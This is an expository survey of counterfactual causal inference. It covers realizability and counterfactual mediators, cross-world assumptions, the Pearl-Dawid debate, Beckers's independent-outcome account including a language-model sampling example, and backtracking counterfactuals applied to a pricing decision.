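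Raghavan and Bareinboim ran 1,000 simulations of such classifiers. Nearly half of the classifiers trained with the interventional penalties had a gap above the 5 percent limit. When the college instead sends each model its own copy of the CV, with a randomly chosen name that suggests one race or the other, it can estimate the gap directly and penalise it. Classifiers trained this way nearly always met the limit.

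### Is a name the same thing as a race?

A critic can reply that neither experiment changes the variable in the claim. The auditors change pixels rather than cars, and the college changes names rather than anybody's race. If the diagram included the pixels, the rate in line 1 of the camera derivation would be an ordinary interventional quantity, and the same goes for the names on the two copies of the CV. The results become counterfactual claims about colour or race only when we add an assumption that connects pixels to colour or names to race.

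Raghavan and Bareinboim spell out that assumption in *Counterfactual Realizability and Decision-Making*, a 2024 version of the work. They call the pixels or the name a counterfactual mediator if it meets three conditions. Each of its values must correspond to exactly one value of X, the experimenter must be able to randomise it, and the decision must respond to it only through the value of X it reveals. They prove that, under these conditions, setting the mediator has the same effect on each unit's decision as setting X for that mechanism alone.

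The conditions are easier to defend for the camera than for names. The auditors can use footage to check whether pixels reliably reveal a car's colour. To test whether editing leaves traces that affect the software, they can turn a blue car red and then blue again, and compare the decision with the original. For names, Raghavan and Bareinboim describe the assumptions as strong. The CV's contents must be unrelated to race, every name on the list must clearly suggest one race, and readers must respond to nothing else in the name. A reader who also infers an applicant's age or social class from the name would break the last condition. If two names on the same list led to different decisions, the college would know that something was wrong, but matching decisions would not rule out another signal that all the names share.

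The simulation shows what happens if names stand in perfectly for race, an assumption Raghavan and Bareinboim built into it. Even under that assumption, the experiment covers only how the models treat the race they perceive. It leaves out how race affected the applicant's schooling and, through it, the rest of the CV. How the models treat perceived race is the right question for an audit of the software, but the critic's reply still holds for a claim about how someone's life would have gone as a member of another race.

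Software can also be an exception to the rule that each mechanism runs only once. When the auditors compare decisions before and after editing, they run the program twice on the same footage. If the program has no random element, they could run it on a blue and a red version of every clip and observe the pair (Y_x, Y_x') directly. The criterion can therefore be stricter than necessary for automated decisions. Holland's problem still applies to people and other things that nobody can reset. For example, a human committee that received the same CV twice under different names would probably notice.

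### Assumptions that join two worlds

Most researchers who estimate a natural direct effect can't change the input to one mechanism alone. Nobody knows how to make a person's cholesterol respond as if they had not exercised while the rest of their body responds as if they had. Researchers therefore rely on cross-world independence, the assumption we used to derive the formula in the exercise example.

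In that example, the natural direct effect was a fall of 7 percentage points in heart disease. Suppose we drop the cross-world assumption but keep everything a trial could establish. With exercise, 20 percent of people would get heart disease if we set their cholesterol high, and 6 percent if we set it low. Half of all people would have high cholesterol without exercise, but we no longer know how that half overlaps with the 20 percent or the 6 percent. If it contained all of the 20 percent and none of the 6 percent, then 26 percent of people would get heart disease if they exercised and kept the cholesterol they would have had without exercise. If it contained all of the 6 percent and none of the 20 percent, the figure would be zero. Since 20 percent get heart disease without exercise, the direct effect could be anything from a fall of 20 points to a rise of 6, so the trial can't settle whether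 exercise helps by this route.

Richardson and Robins (2023), in *Potential outcome and decision theoretic foundations for statistical causality*, object that Pearl's usual assumption that background factors are independent is untestable and adds a vast number of assumptions that most purposes don't need. They prefer models that impose independence only within a single setting, such as Robins's 1986 model.

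In 2013 Richardson and Robins introduced a graph for these models, the single-world intervention graph. To draw it, we split the treatment into two nodes. One node keeps the arrows into the treatment and stands for its natural value X. The other keeps the arrows out and stands for the value x that we impose, and every variable downstream of it becomes a potential response to x. In the drug example, the arrow from the symptom Z ends at X, and a separate arrow runs from x to Y_x. The only path between X and Y_x goes through Z, so among patients with the same symptom, the treatment they would have received is independent of how they would respond to x.

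This independence was the key step in computing the effect of treatment on the treated, so the single-world approach can support that claim. It does not support the usual formula for the natural direct effect, because we cannot read the required cross-world independence off the graph. The graph for "exercise, with cholesterol set to w" contains the cholesterol level the person would have with exercise, but not the level without it. *Counterfactual Spaces* (2026) treats such graphs as useful for reading off independences, but not as a foundation for counterfactuals.

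The restriction brings the approach close to Dawid's. Richardson and Robins show that a reformulated version of his decision diagrams corresponds to their single-world graphs.

Yang and Bareinboim defend Pearl's side in *A Hierarchy of Graphical Models for Counterfactual Inferences* (2025). They accept that some independence assumptions can never be tested, but argue that whether an assumption is testable depends on which actions the experimenter can perform, not on how many worlds it mentions. For example, P(Y_x = y | X = x') involves two worlds, because Y_x is the outcome when we impose x and X is the choice people make when left alone. Researchers can still measure it if they record each person's choice before overriding it. By the same reasoning, the assumption behind a natural direct effect is testable only where someone can give two mechanisms different inputs, as with the camera.

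This answers the objection in principle, but it gives little help to a researcher studying exercise, who needs the assumption because they cannot run the experiment that could test it.

### How much a missing arrow can mean

Yang and Bareinboim recast the dispute as a choice about how strong the assumptions in a causal diagram should be. They add two levels to the causal hierarchy, between interventions and counterfactuals. Level 2.25 contains the distributions we can sample by recording the natural value of X and then giving the same value of X to every mechanism that depends on it. Level 2.5 also allows different mechanisms to receive different values, and it contains every distribution that passes Raghavan and Bareinboim's criterion.

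The same diagram makes more assumptions when we read it at a higher level. Take one where X affects Z and Y, and no two of the three variables share background factors:

| Level | Part of what the missing two-headed arrows mean | How to test it |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | P(Z_x) = P(Z \| x) and P(Y_x) = P(Y \| x) | Compare a trial with records |
| 2.25 | X, Z_x and Y_x are independent | Record X, then impose one value |
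| 2.5 | X, Z_x and Y_x' are independent | Record X, then give Z and Y different values |
| 3 | X, all of Z's responses together and all of Y's responses together are independent | No known experiment |

Each reading includes the assumptions of those below it. Yang and Bareinboim recommend the lowest one that can answer the question, since its assumptions are the easiest to refute. Robins's model belongs at level 2.25, while the natural direct effect needs level 2.5. Using a full level 3 model to estimate the natural direct effect adds assumptions, for example that a person's pair of responses (Z_x, Z_x') is independent of X. This assumption is unnecessary for the estimate, and nobody can check it.

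Their rules for deriving formulas at levels 2.25 and 2.5 are those of the counterfactual calculus, restricted so that every expression in a derivation stays within the chosen level. They prove that the restricted rules are complete, so a researcher who rejects level 3 assumptions can still derive every level 2.5 formula that the level 2.5 reading supports.

### Where measurement stops

Counterfactual data may help us calculate counterfactual quantities that we can't measure, just as ordinary records sometimes let us calculate the effect of an action. *Causal Identification from Counterfactual Data* (Raghavan and Bareinboim, 2026) gives an algorithm that takes a diagram and any collection of observational, experimental and counterfactual data, and finds a formula for calculating a counterfactual quantity from them whenever one exists.

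They then proved that researchers can't calculate any claim beyond level 2.5 from a diagram, even with all the data that experiments could provide in principle. Exact answers there require assumptions that a diagram does not contain, such as that the drug harms nobody. Up to level 2.5, researchers with a suitable diagram can calculate some claims about actions from records, some level 2.25 claims from trials, and some level 2.5 claims from level 2.25 data.

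In the drug example, the experiment with the coin would show that, of 7,100 patients whose doctors withhold the drug, about 350 would recover with it and 4,830 would not recover without it. It would not show how many patients belong to both groups. The equations give an overlap of 105, but the data are consistent with any number from 0 to 350.

Counterfactual data can still narrow such ranges. Raghavan and Bareinboim simulated a version of the camera example with three car colours and drew 10,000 samples from each distribution. They estimated the probability that a driver who did not get a ticket would have got one with another colour of car. The true value was 0.395, and the range was much narrower with counterfactual data than with ordinary experiments alone. Ordinary experiments also left a range for the ticket rate used to calculate the natural direct effect, while counterfactual data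 gave its true value, 0.686. They found the same pattern in five randomly generated models.

All these results take the diagram as given and assume that the experimenter can carry out the randomisation. Park and Lee (2026), in *Generalizing Causal Decision-Making*, use realizability to choose which actions a learning system should try. They require the experimenter's capabilities to be stated explicitly, because a counterfactual can be defined mathematically even if no available experiment can produce it.

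*Canonical Representations of Markovian Structural Causal Models* (2025) proposes treating the claims that experiments cannot test as an explicit choice. Its method separates a model into two parts. One contains the distribution of each potential response taken separately, which experiments can typically test. The other describes how a unit's responses under different treatments are related, which the paper calls arbitrary and unfalsifiable. An analyst estimates the first part from data and chooses the second. In the trial where 10 percent of patients died in both groups, for example, the analyst could choose "the drug affects nobody" or "the drug saves 10 percent and kills 10 percent" without changing any prediction that a trial could check.

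## Must the world be deterministic for a counterfactual to have an answer?

Analysts who choose "the drug affects nobody" and those who choose "the drug saves 10 percent and kills 10 percent" both assume that each patient's responses to the drug and the placebo are fixed before treatment. Dawid (2000), in *Causal inference without counterfactuals*, called this assumption fatalism and wanted statisticians to do without it. If chance can affect the outcome after treatment, there may be no fact about a patient who got the drug that determines what would have happened on the placebo.

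He also objected that we can't use data to check an assumption about how a patient's two responses are related, even when our conclusions depend on it. Neyman made an early assumption of this kind when he set the correlation to 1.

Dawid argued that we can learn the effects of actions without assuming that the world is deterministic. If you have a headache and are deciding whether to take aspirin, you need to know the chance that it will go away with aspirin, say 30 percent, and the chance without, say 12 percent. You don't need to know whether the people who would recover without aspirin are among those who would recover with it. But if you took aspirin, your headache went away, and you wonder whether the aspirin cured it, the answer does depend on that overlap. Dawid accepted that this is a counterfactual question, but thought that we could generally answer it unambiguously only with an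 essentially deterministic theory.

### Pearl's defence of determinism

In his *Comment* on Dawid's paper, Pearl accepts that it looks "horridly fatalistic" to say that a person's name determines how they will respond to treatment and to no treatment. But he takes u to cover everything that might affect the response, including things that happen after the treatment. Once all of that is fixed, a yes-or-no outcome can depend on a yes-or-no treatment in only four ways, which are the four response types. On this view, which Pearl traces to Laplace, nature's laws are deterministic and probabilities reflect our ignorance of the conditions. He thinks only quantum phenomena might conflict with this view.

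Pearl also says that scientific laws imply many counterfactuals. We can use Ohm's law to calculate what the voltage across a resistor would have been if the current had been different, and we test the law without ever passing two different currents through the resistor at once.

Pearl then argues that Dawid's complaint about untestable assumptions is self-defeating. If a conclusion has practical consequences, we can use them to test the assumption behind it, and if it has none, relying on an untestable assumption does no harm. For example, Pearl reads "the aspirin cured my headache" as a prediction that aspirin will help with the next one. Researchers could test this by following people through many headaches and checking whether those who recovered after taking aspirin the first time benefit more than average later.

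This would show whether people differ in lasting ways, but not what the aspirin did the first time. Suppose everyone has the same chances in every headache, and the outcome of each headache is independent of the others. Then a recovery after aspirin would not help us predict the next headache, but we could still ask whether the aspirin caused that recovery. Raghavan and Bareinboim, too, would count the second headache as a new unit.

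Pearl's argument from method is stronger. He thinks scientists should ask testable questions but may use whatever theoretical terms help to answer them, as mathematicians use imaginary numbers to prove facts about real ones. Dawid had accepted the bounds that Balke and Pearl derived for trials in which some patients ignore their assigned treatment. Pearl points out that the probabilities that reach those bounds describe patients with fixed responses, an assumption Dawid rejected. This shows that fixed responses are useful in calculations, but it doesn't show that real patients have them.

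In another comment, James Robins and Sander Greenland thought Dawid had focused too narrowly on randomised experiments in which everyone complies. They argued that researchers who use observational data, or trials where patients don't comply, can't avoid relying on counterfactuals or something logically equivalent.

### Doing without potential outcomes

Dawid's later work answers that challenge with a variable that marks whether we are observing a system or acting on it. Dawid (2021), in *Decision-theoretic foundations for statistical causality*, calls it a regime indicator. For the drug and the symptom, the indicator F_X has three values:

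- F_X = 1: doctors give everyone the drug.
- F_X = 0: doctors withhold it from everyone.
- F_X = ∅: doctors prescribe as they usually do.

F_X has no probability distribution. It labels the regime, meaning the arrangement under which the data arise, and each regime has its own distribution of symptom, treatment and recovery. Causal assumptions are then claims that some part of this distribution is the same in every regime.

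The simplest such assumption is that Y is independent of F_X given X. It means that people who take the drug recover at the same rate whether they took it in the usual way or because someone imposed it. That is false in the example, where 74 percent of the usual takers recover but only 25 percent would recover if everyone took the drug. Two weaker assumptions do hold:

- Z is independent of F_X. The symptom is equally common in every regime.
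- Y is independent of F_X given X and Z. Among people with the same symptom and the same treatment, the recovery rate is the same in every regime.

We can use them to get from the hospital's records to the effect of the drug:

1. P(y | F_X = 1) = Σ_z P(y | z, X = 1, F_X = 1) P(z | F_X = 1), by ordinary probability.
2. = Σ_z P(y | z, X = 1, F_X = ∅) P(z | F_X = ∅), by the two assumptions.

The second line is the back-door formula, which contains only quantities from the records and gives 0.25, as before. The derivation uses no potential responses or background factors and involves no claim about what would have happened to Ann or Ben.

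Dawid regards causal inference as a tool for making decisions. A person choosing an action assigns a loss to each outcome, calculates the expected loss under each available action, and picks the action with the smallest expected loss. Dawid calls the distributions in this calculation hypothetical because the person has not yet acted, so the distributions contradict no known fact.

### The exchange of 2021 to 2024

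In *Comment on: "Decision-theoretic foundations for statistical causality"*, Shpitser (2022) doubted that causal inference is only about decisions, since many researchers run studies to establish a scientific relationship that may never directly inform a particular decision. But he liked that Dawid attaches regime indicators only to variables someone could act on, whereas Pearl's models allow interventions on every variable.

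Shpitser showed that this restriction can be less limiting than one might expect. Suppose smoking affects cancer only through tar in the lungs, and a hidden factor affects both smoking and cancer. Researchers usually derive the effect of smoking from observational data by supposing, as an intermediate step, that someone sets the amount of tar. Shpitser derived the same formula with a regime indicator for smoking alone. Dawid's *Response to Shpitser* (2022) gives a second derivation that also avoids setting the amount of tar. Dawid added that his approach needs no diagram, because the algebra of conditional independence is enough.

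Pearl (2022), in *Causation and decision*, agreed that the indicator lets Dawid do everything the do-calculus can do. In his view, Dawid gives up the whole counterfactual level in exchange, including the probabilities of causation and much of the analysis of direct and indirect effects.

Pearl also denied that Dawid could avoid causal arrows. He argued that records of crowing and sunrise fit "crowing affects sunrise" as well as "sunrise affects crowing", so we need causal knowledge to decide where an indicator belongs. In *Response to Pearl*, Dawid (2022) replied that he doesn't add indicators to a diagram of mere associations, but includes them from the start. If F → crowing → sunrise, the chance of sunrise given crowing is the same whether the rooster crows by itself or we force it to. If F → crowing ← sunrise, nothing we do to the rooster affects the sunrise. Without F, the two diagrams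 would fit the same records. The disagreement on this point is largely about notation, since both men start from causal judgements that the records alone can't supply.

Pearl and Dawid disagree about what an arrow means. Pearl thinks people store causal knowledge as "who listens to whom", which lets us say that the moon causes tides without imagining an intervention on the moon. Dawid found the metaphor obscure, and said that when Pearl explains it with functions, Pearl returns to SCMs and their "mysterious" error terms. Dawid asked why these terms, and nothing else, should be the same in the actual and counterfactual worlds. The example of Joe's exam raises a similar difficulty, since extra homework might have made him sleep less and so changed his U_Y.

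By then the dispute had also reached the choice of medical treatments. In *Personalised Decision-Making without Counterfactuals*, Dawid and Senn (2023) called the approach of Pearl and others "dangerously misguided".

Richardson and Robins, whose single-world graphs closely match Dawid's regimes, joined the debate in 2023. They thought he needed a variable for the treatment people would naturally take, partly to define the effect of treatment on the treated. Dawid (2024) denied this in *Potential outcomes and decision-theoretic foundations for statistical causality*. If some characteristic accounts for all the confounding, we can take the effect of the treatment at each value of that characteristic, then average these effects over the people who normally take the treatment.

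In the drug example, that characteristic is natural resistance. The drug raises the recovery rate of resistant patients from 70 to 100 percent and lowers everyone else's from 30 percent to zero. Resistant patients are 74 percent of the takers, so the average effect on takers is 0.74 × 30 − 0.26 × 30, or about 14 percentage points. This matches the gap between 74 and 60 percent that we found with counterfactuals, but each effect in this calculation is the effect of an action.

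Dawid wrote that potential outcomes are "totally inessential" for the effects of actions but "seem unavoidable" for genuine counterfactuals. So he and Pearl agree that nobody can say whether aspirin cured Ann's headache without comparing two outcomes, but they still disagree about whether those outcomes have to be fixed in advance.

### Beckers's case against universal determinism

In *Causal Counterfactuals Reconsidered*, Sander Beckers agrees with Dawid that fixed responses need not correspond to anything in the world, and with Pearl that counterfactuals can have a general meaning.

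Beckers criticizes a device that we used for the trial with equal death rates, where we made the response type a background factor. Pearl can turn any probabilistic model into a deterministic one by adding such a response variable for each modelled variable. These new variables contain all the randomness, leaving none in the equations. Pearl has said that the value of a response variable may stand either for a person's name or for the characteristics that matter to the response. Beckers objects that these are very different, because characteristics have to exist, while a name is only a label.

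Beckers therefore considers only models that meet two conditions. Every variable, including the background factors, must stand for a real property, and any combination of their values must make sense. The model must also be causally complete, meaning that it includes every cause of its variables. He proves that we can't always make such a model deterministic by adding more real variables.

A dial and a lamp can illustrate his proof. The dial has three settings, and the lamp is red at setting 1, amber at 2 and green at 3. Nothing about the dial is finer than its setting. Let Z, a real feature of the dial, be 1 at setting 1 and 0 otherwise. The lamp is red when Z is 1, but it is sometimes amber and sometimes green when Z is 0, so a model with only Z and the colour is probabilistic.

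To make the model deterministic, we would add a factor W that selects amber or green when Z is 0. Every value of W must be possible with every value of Z, so W would also have two possible values when the dial is at setting 1. That would divide setting 1 into two finer states, but we assumed that nothing is finer than the setting. So no real factor can serve as W, even though the dial determines the colour exactly.

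How we group the settings matters. If there are four equally likely settings and Z separates 1 and 2 from 3 and 4, we could let W be whether the setting is odd or even. W is a real property, each of its values can occur with either value of Z, and Z and W together determine the colour.

A similar example violates the Markov condition, which requires that once we know a variable's direct causes, it is independent of everything it doesn't affect. Every SCM with independent background factors satisfies this condition, and Pearl holds that any model will if we include all the hidden common causes. Beckers takes a number X, equally likely to be anything from 1 to 100, and two effects, Y and A, that both copy it. He describes the cause only by whether X is at most 40. If it is, the chance that Y is 10 is 1 in 40, but if we also learn that A is 10, Y must be 10, although neither affects the other.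 As with the dial, adding another real variable can't repair the model.

The natural reply is that we chose our variables badly and should have used X or the setting of the dial. Philosophers give this reply to a well-known example in which a cue ball strikes two balls and sends both into pockets. If we record only that there was a collision, learning that one ball went in makes it more likely that the other did. If we record the cue ball's exact momentum, the dependence disappears. Beckers answers that nobody has a non-circular criterion for good variables.

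One could also use the detailed model to answer counterfactual questions about the coarse one. Beckers gives three reasons not to rely on this. A detailed deterministic model may not exist. Some causes, such as inflation or a civil war, are too vague to match with microscopic states. And a coarse supposition can be ambiguous. For example, supposing that the dial had not been at setting 1 leaves open whether it would have been at 2 or 3.

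His examples assume that there is a finest level of description, which he thinks few people would deny. They show that determinism at that level does not guarantee determinism among the variables we use. In medicine, the vagueness and our ignorance of the details probably matter more than the proof.

### Independent outcomes

Beckers still defines potential responses in his models, one for each set of values of a variable's direct causes. But he makes them independent of one another, so knowing how a patient responded to the drug gives us no information about how they would have responded without it, beyond what we already know from the model's variables.

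Suppose that researchers choose at random who gets a drug, and that 90 percent recover with it and 60 percent without. One patient took the drug and recovered. What is the probability that they needed it? Pearl's approach allows any mixture of response types that fits the two rates, while Beckers's allows only one:

| | Drug harms nobody | Independent responses | Drug harms as many as possible |
|---|---|---|---|
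| Recovers either way | 60% | 54% | 50% |
| Recovers only with the drug | 30% | 36% | 40% |
| Recovers only without it | 0% | 6% | 10% |
| Recovers neither way | 10% | 4% | 0% |
| Probability of necessity | 0.33 | 0.40 | 0.44 |

The probability of necessity lies between 0.33 and 0.44 on Pearl's account and is exactly 0.40 on Beckers's. On Beckers's account, the patient's recovery shows that they respond well to the drug but does not change their 0.60 chance of recovering without it, so their chance of not recovering without it is 0.40.

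The two accounts give similar answers here because most people recover with or without the drug. If instead 30 percent recovered with the drug and 50 percent without it, Pearl's interval would run from 0 to 1, while Beckers would still give a single answer, 0.50.

The same idea works in a model with many variables. If the supposition doesn't change a variable's causes, the variable keeps its actual value. Otherwise, we draw a new value from its distribution given its new causes. If our model of the coin bet includes the coin, you would certainly have won by guessing tails. If we leave out the coin and specify only that each guess wins half the time, the probability that you would have won is one half.

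Sainyam Galhotra and Joseph Halpern independently reached the same account in 2024. They start from an SCM with response variables and calculate the probability of each response type by multiplying the probabilities of its responses. For example, the share who recover only with the drug is 0.9 × 0.4, or 36 percent. Beckers proves that their account and his always agree.

His earlier account gives a probability of 0.09 to the claim that an untreated patient who didn't recover both would and would not have recovered with the drug, because it treats this as two separate statements about chances and multiplies 0.9 by 0.1. The new account gives zero, as Pearl's does. His two accounts agree on the probabilities of necessity and sufficiency.

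Dawid had already proposed independence in his 2000 paper for cases where we know all the relevant characteristics of a unit, and Robins and Greenland described a similar model in their comment on the paper.

### What justifies independence, and what it costs

Independence is easiest to believe when chance enters each outcome separately. Beckers cites an example by Andrew Gelman and Jonas Mikhaeil (2025) about Russian roulette. A player must spin and fire one of two guns, each loaded with a single bullet. One gun has six chambers and the other has seven. Suppose the player chose the six-chamber gun and died. Given only the two death rates, the probability that the player would also have died with the other gun could be anywhere from 0 to 6/7. But the spins of the two guns are unrelated, so 1/7 is the sensible answer.

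Beckers extends this reasoning to every complete model, meaning one that contains all the causes. He argues that nothing real is then left to connect what happened with what would have happened. In his view, an outcome that never occurred is only an artefact of the notation, and treating it as independent keeps it from affecting anything else.

That argument depends heavily on the model being complete. In the drug-and-symptom example, a trial would show that 25 percent recover with the drug and 40 percent without it. If we treated drug and recovery as the whole model, independence would imply a 60 percent chance that a patient who recovered on the drug would not have recovered without it. When we add natural resistance to the model, the answer becomes 30 percent, which is the true figure.

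When a model leaves out causes of recovery, assuming independence will often make the drug look more necessary than it was. If healthier people are more likely to recover with or without treatment, then someone who recovered on the drug is probably healthier than average, and so more likely to have recovered without it than independence implies. A researcher can show that a model is incomplete by finding another characteristic that predicts recovery, but failing to find one does not show that the model is complete. Pearl's interval is less precise, but it holds however many causes of recovery the researcher has missed.

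Assuming independence can also discard what we know about a person. Joe's counterfactual exam score of 1.90 is based on the U_Y we inferred from his actual score. If U_Y were pure chance in a complete model, we would draw it again, and his expected score with more homework would be 1.15, whatever he had actually scored. If U_Y stands for lasting ability, 1.90 is the better answer.

A critic can also say that independence is another choice that no experiment can test. *Canonical Representations of Markovian Structural Causal Models* considers a trial in which health varies around an average that depends on the dose, with a standard deviation of 1. The average is about 7.8 at a dose of 4 and 9.7 at a dose of 6. Alice took a dose of 4 and her health was only 5. The counterfactual question is what her health would have been at a dose of 6.

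If she kept her rank among patients, the answer is 6.9. If the ranks reversed, so that patients who do worst on one dose do best on the other, it is 12.6. The paper also describes a model in which responses to similar doses are similar, which gives an average of about 8.0. If her responses to the two doses are independent, the answer is 9.7, the same as for any other patient. All four assumptions are consistent with any result the trial could produce. What we know about bodies makes reversed ranks seem unlikely for a medicine, but it also counts against independence.

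Beckers's account is easiest to defend for systems that people have built, since their designers can know all the causes, and he applies it to language models. Such a model gives each possible next word a probability, and a program picks one using pseudo-random numbers. If we save those numbers, we can change the prompt and replay them, so a counterfactual about this program has a definite answer that we can check. But two programs that use the same probabilities can give different answers. Suppose the probabilities of "red", "green" and "blue" are 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 after one prompt and 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5 after another, and the program picked "green" after the first. One kind of program lays the probabilities end to end in that order, draws a number between 0 and 1, and picks the word whose interval contains it. It would certainly have picked "blue" after the second prompt. The Gumbel-max method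 adds separate random noise to the logarithm of each word's probability and picks the word with the highest total. It would have kept "green" with probability 0.77. Beckers regards the random number generator as a detail of implementation that we should usually ignore. He treats the responses to the two prompts as independent, which gives "green" a probability of 0.30. To find out what this particular program would have done, we should replay its numbers. For a question about the language model itself, apart from any program that samples from it, the choice among the three answers is a convention.

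## If anything may be supposed, can a counterfactual still guide a choice?

When nothing depends on which word a program would have picked, we can settle the matter by convention. A firm that wonders whether it should have cut its prices wants to know what to do next time, so a convention is no use to it. Yet the answer seems to depend on what the speaker decides to suppose. At its strongest, the worry is this:

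1. People may suppose anything, including things that could not have happened.
2. The speaker chooses which other facts stay the same under the supposition.
3. So for any option, somebody can find a true counterfactual in which it turns out well and another in which it turns out badly.
4. Statements that support an option and its opposite equally well recommend neither.
5. So counterfactuals as such recommend nothing.

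Pearl's models come close to granting premise 1. We can replace any variable's equation with any constant, so an intervention can always make the supposition true, as von Kügelgen, Mohamed and Beckers (2022) point out in *Backtracking Counterfactuals*. In *Some thoughts on "The Nature of Counterfactuals"*, a post on the forum LessWrong, the pseudonymous tailcalled (2022) says that causes are real but that people made up counterfactuals.

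Premise 2 has a longer history. The philosopher Nelson Goodman's *The Problem of Counterfactual Conditionals* (1947) considers a dry match that nobody struck. If we hold its dryness fixed, it would have lit if someone had struck it. If we instead hold fixed the fact that it did not light, we get the odd result that striking it would have made it wet. W. V. Quine gave a similar pair in 1960. If Caesar had been in command in a modern war, he would have used the atom bomb or catapults, depending on whether we hold fixed the century's weapons or Caesar's own knowledge.

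*Causal counterfactuals without miracles or backtracking* (Gallow, 2022) discusses a case from Frank Jackson in which two people stand on a high roof with no safety net below. One says, "If you were to jump, you would die." The other replies that they have no death wish, so if they were to jump, there would be a net. Neither seems to have said anything false, because the first holds the missing net fixed and the second holds their own wish to live fixed.

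None of these writers takes steps 3, 4 and 5, and most would reject the conclusion. Step 3 is the weak point, because both speakers on the roof may be right, but somebody deciding whether to jump can use only one of their remarks.

### Two managers and a price cut

Suppose a firm sells 200 − 15P + 13R units, where P is its own price and R is its rival's. Both charge 20, so the firm sells 160 units and takes in 3,200. Afterwards, two managers argue about whether it should have charged 16.

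| | Rival's price | Units sold | Revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| What happened, at a price of 20 | 20 | 160 | 3,200 |
| Price of 16, rival stays put | 20 | 220 | 3,520 |
| Price of 16, rival matches it | 16 | 168 | 2,688 |

One manager says that revenue would have been 3,520, and the other says 2,688. In an SCM, they are describing the results of two different interventions, do(P = 16, R = 20) and do(P = 16, R = 16). The potential responses have different subscripts, so the two figures do not contradict each other.

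The firm sets only its own price, though, so the option it had was do(P = 16) alone. The rival's equation determines what R would have been. If that equation is R ← P, the rival matches every change and the cut would have lost money. If it is R ← 20, the rival ignores the firm's price and the cut would have made money. The cut gains 320 if the rival does nothing, and each unit the rival takes off its own price costs the firm 208, so charging 16 would have paid if the rival had responded with a cut of less than about 1.54.

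This blocks step 3. The managers can suppose whatever they like about the rival, but its behaviour doesn't depend on what they suppose. They can find out how it reacted to earlier price changes, or cut the price in one town and see how it responds.

The managers still have to choose what goes into the model. If they left the rival out and used records from a period when it held its price at 20, they would find that sales equal 460 − 15P. If they used records from a period when the rival matched their price, they would find that sales equal 200 − 2P. Each equation would fit its own period perfectly but be unreliable for predicting sales in the other.

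They also have to choose the outcome. If each unit costs 10 to make, the firm made a profit of 1,600 at the old price. At 16 it would have made 1,320, even if the rival had not responded, so the price cut would have raised revenue but lowered profit. Step 5 is true in the sense that a counterfactual can't settle what to do until somebody decides what they want. The same is true of a weather forecast, which is still useful for deciding whether to take an umbrella.

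### Why not write down any model you like?

Someone could renew the objection by saying that we can choose the equations as freely as the supposition. Gallow's example is "had I not cut my toenails on November 8th, 2016, Trump wouldn't have won". Anybody can build a model in which this is true, with one variable for the toenails, another for the election and an equation that sets the second equal to the first. Gallow concludes that writing down a model proves nothing, and that we need an account of when a model is correct.

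His account has three conditions, which he states for a model with a single equation:

- The variables must not overlap. At the least, every combination of their values must be possible.
- If we vary the causes on the right-hand side, the equation must go on holding in every possibility that is not too different from the actual world.
- None of those causes may influence another, since a model with only one equation implies that there are no other influences among its variables.

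The toenail model fails the second condition, because in some possibilities much like ours he leaves his toenails alone and Trump still wins. The managers' model could fail the third condition without their noticing. If they write down only the sales equation, they are claiming that the rival's price does not respond to theirs. If it does respond, their model is wrong, and a manager who prefers that model is mistaken about the rival.

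Gallow relies on our intuitive standards of similarity at the time of the supposed change to decide what counts as "not too different". People can therefore still disagree about whether a model is correct, and a firm that can't experiment may never find out how its rival would have reacted. This is the usual uncertainty about causes, and it doesn't justify picking any answer we like.

### Three rules for what stays fixed

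Lewis, Pearl and the defenders of backtracking each have a general rule for what else changes when we suppose something false.

Under Lewis's rule, a counterfactual is true if its second half holds in the possible worlds closest to ours in which its first half is true. Kit Fine objected in 1975 that if Nixon had pressed the nuclear button, there would have been a holocaust, but the rule seems to imply otherwise, because a world in which the wiring failed would look far more like ours. Lewis answered in 1979 with a ranking in which the closest worlds match ours exactly until shortly before the supposed event, when a "small miracle", a local breach of the laws of nature, brings it about. Gallow judges that this ranking did not solve the problem.

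Pearl's rule replaces the equation for the supposed variable and keeps the background factors unchanged. He saw this as a principled substitute for Lewis's miracles, and argued that the two accounts are largely equivalent.

Backtracking keeps every equation and lets the background factors differ. It explains the supposed change by changing its causes. Von Kügelgen and colleagues gave the first general definition of it for SCMs, and they use this model:

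- X ← U_X
- Y ← X + U_Y
- Z ← X + Y + U_Z

We observe X = 1, Y = 2 and Z = 2, so the background factors must be 1, 1 and −1. What would Z have been if Y had been 3? With Pearl's rule, X stays at 1 and Z is 1 + 3 − 1 = 3. With backtracking, U_X and U_Y must now add up to 3, and there are endless ways to achieve that:

- If only U_Y changes, to 2, then X stays at 1 and Z is 3.
- If only U_X changes, to 2, then X is 2 and Z is 4.
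- If both change to 1.5, then X is 1.5 and Z is 3.5.

To choose among these, the modeller needs a measure of how close each alternative background is to the real one. Von Kügelgen and colleagues use a probability distribution centred on the real values, which gives an average Z of 3 + r/(1 + r), where r is the variance of U_X divided by the variance of U_Y. The average is 3.5 if the two variances are equal, close to 3 if U_X has a much smaller variance than U_Y, and close to 4 if U_Y has the much smaller variance.

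So premise 2 has some force against backtracking, because the answer depends on a choice that data do not settle. De Aguas and Jullum (2026), in *Scope-Restricted Backtracking Counterfactuals*, consider unrestricted backtracking too permissive for explaining outcomes, since it lets any background factor change, even an irrelevant one. They have the modeller list the factors that may differ and hold the rest at their actual values. In the example above, the answer is 3 if only U_Y may differ and 4 if only U_X may differ. If only U_Z may differ, the supposition is impossible, because U_Z has no effect on Y. The modeller still has to choose, but the choice is now explicit. De Aguas and Jullum say that observational data do not generally determine how to pair a real background with an alternative one, and they suggest checking how much the answer varies with the choice.

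Backtracking does limit premise 1. If Y always equals X and has no background factor of its own, the two can't differ while the equations hold, so we can't suppose that they differ.

### Which rule suits a decision?

We can see the difference by giving both firms in the pricing example the same wholesale cost, C. The rival charges C, and our firm charges C + D, where D is a mark-up or discount that its managers choose. At the start, C is 20 and D is 0. What if our price had been 16?

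| Rule | How the price comes to be 16 | Rival's price | Revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lewis | A small miracle just before the decision | 20 | 3,520 |
| Pearl | Replace our price equation with 16 | 20 | 3,520 |
| Backtracking through D | The managers give a discount of 4 | 20 | 3,520 |
| Backtracking through C | The wholesale cost is 16 | 16 | 2,688 |

The last row is a sensible answer for an economic historian who asks what the market would have looked like with our price at 16, given that prices normally follow costs. But the managers were deciding whether to offer a discount, which would not have changed the wholesale cost, so they need one of the other rows.

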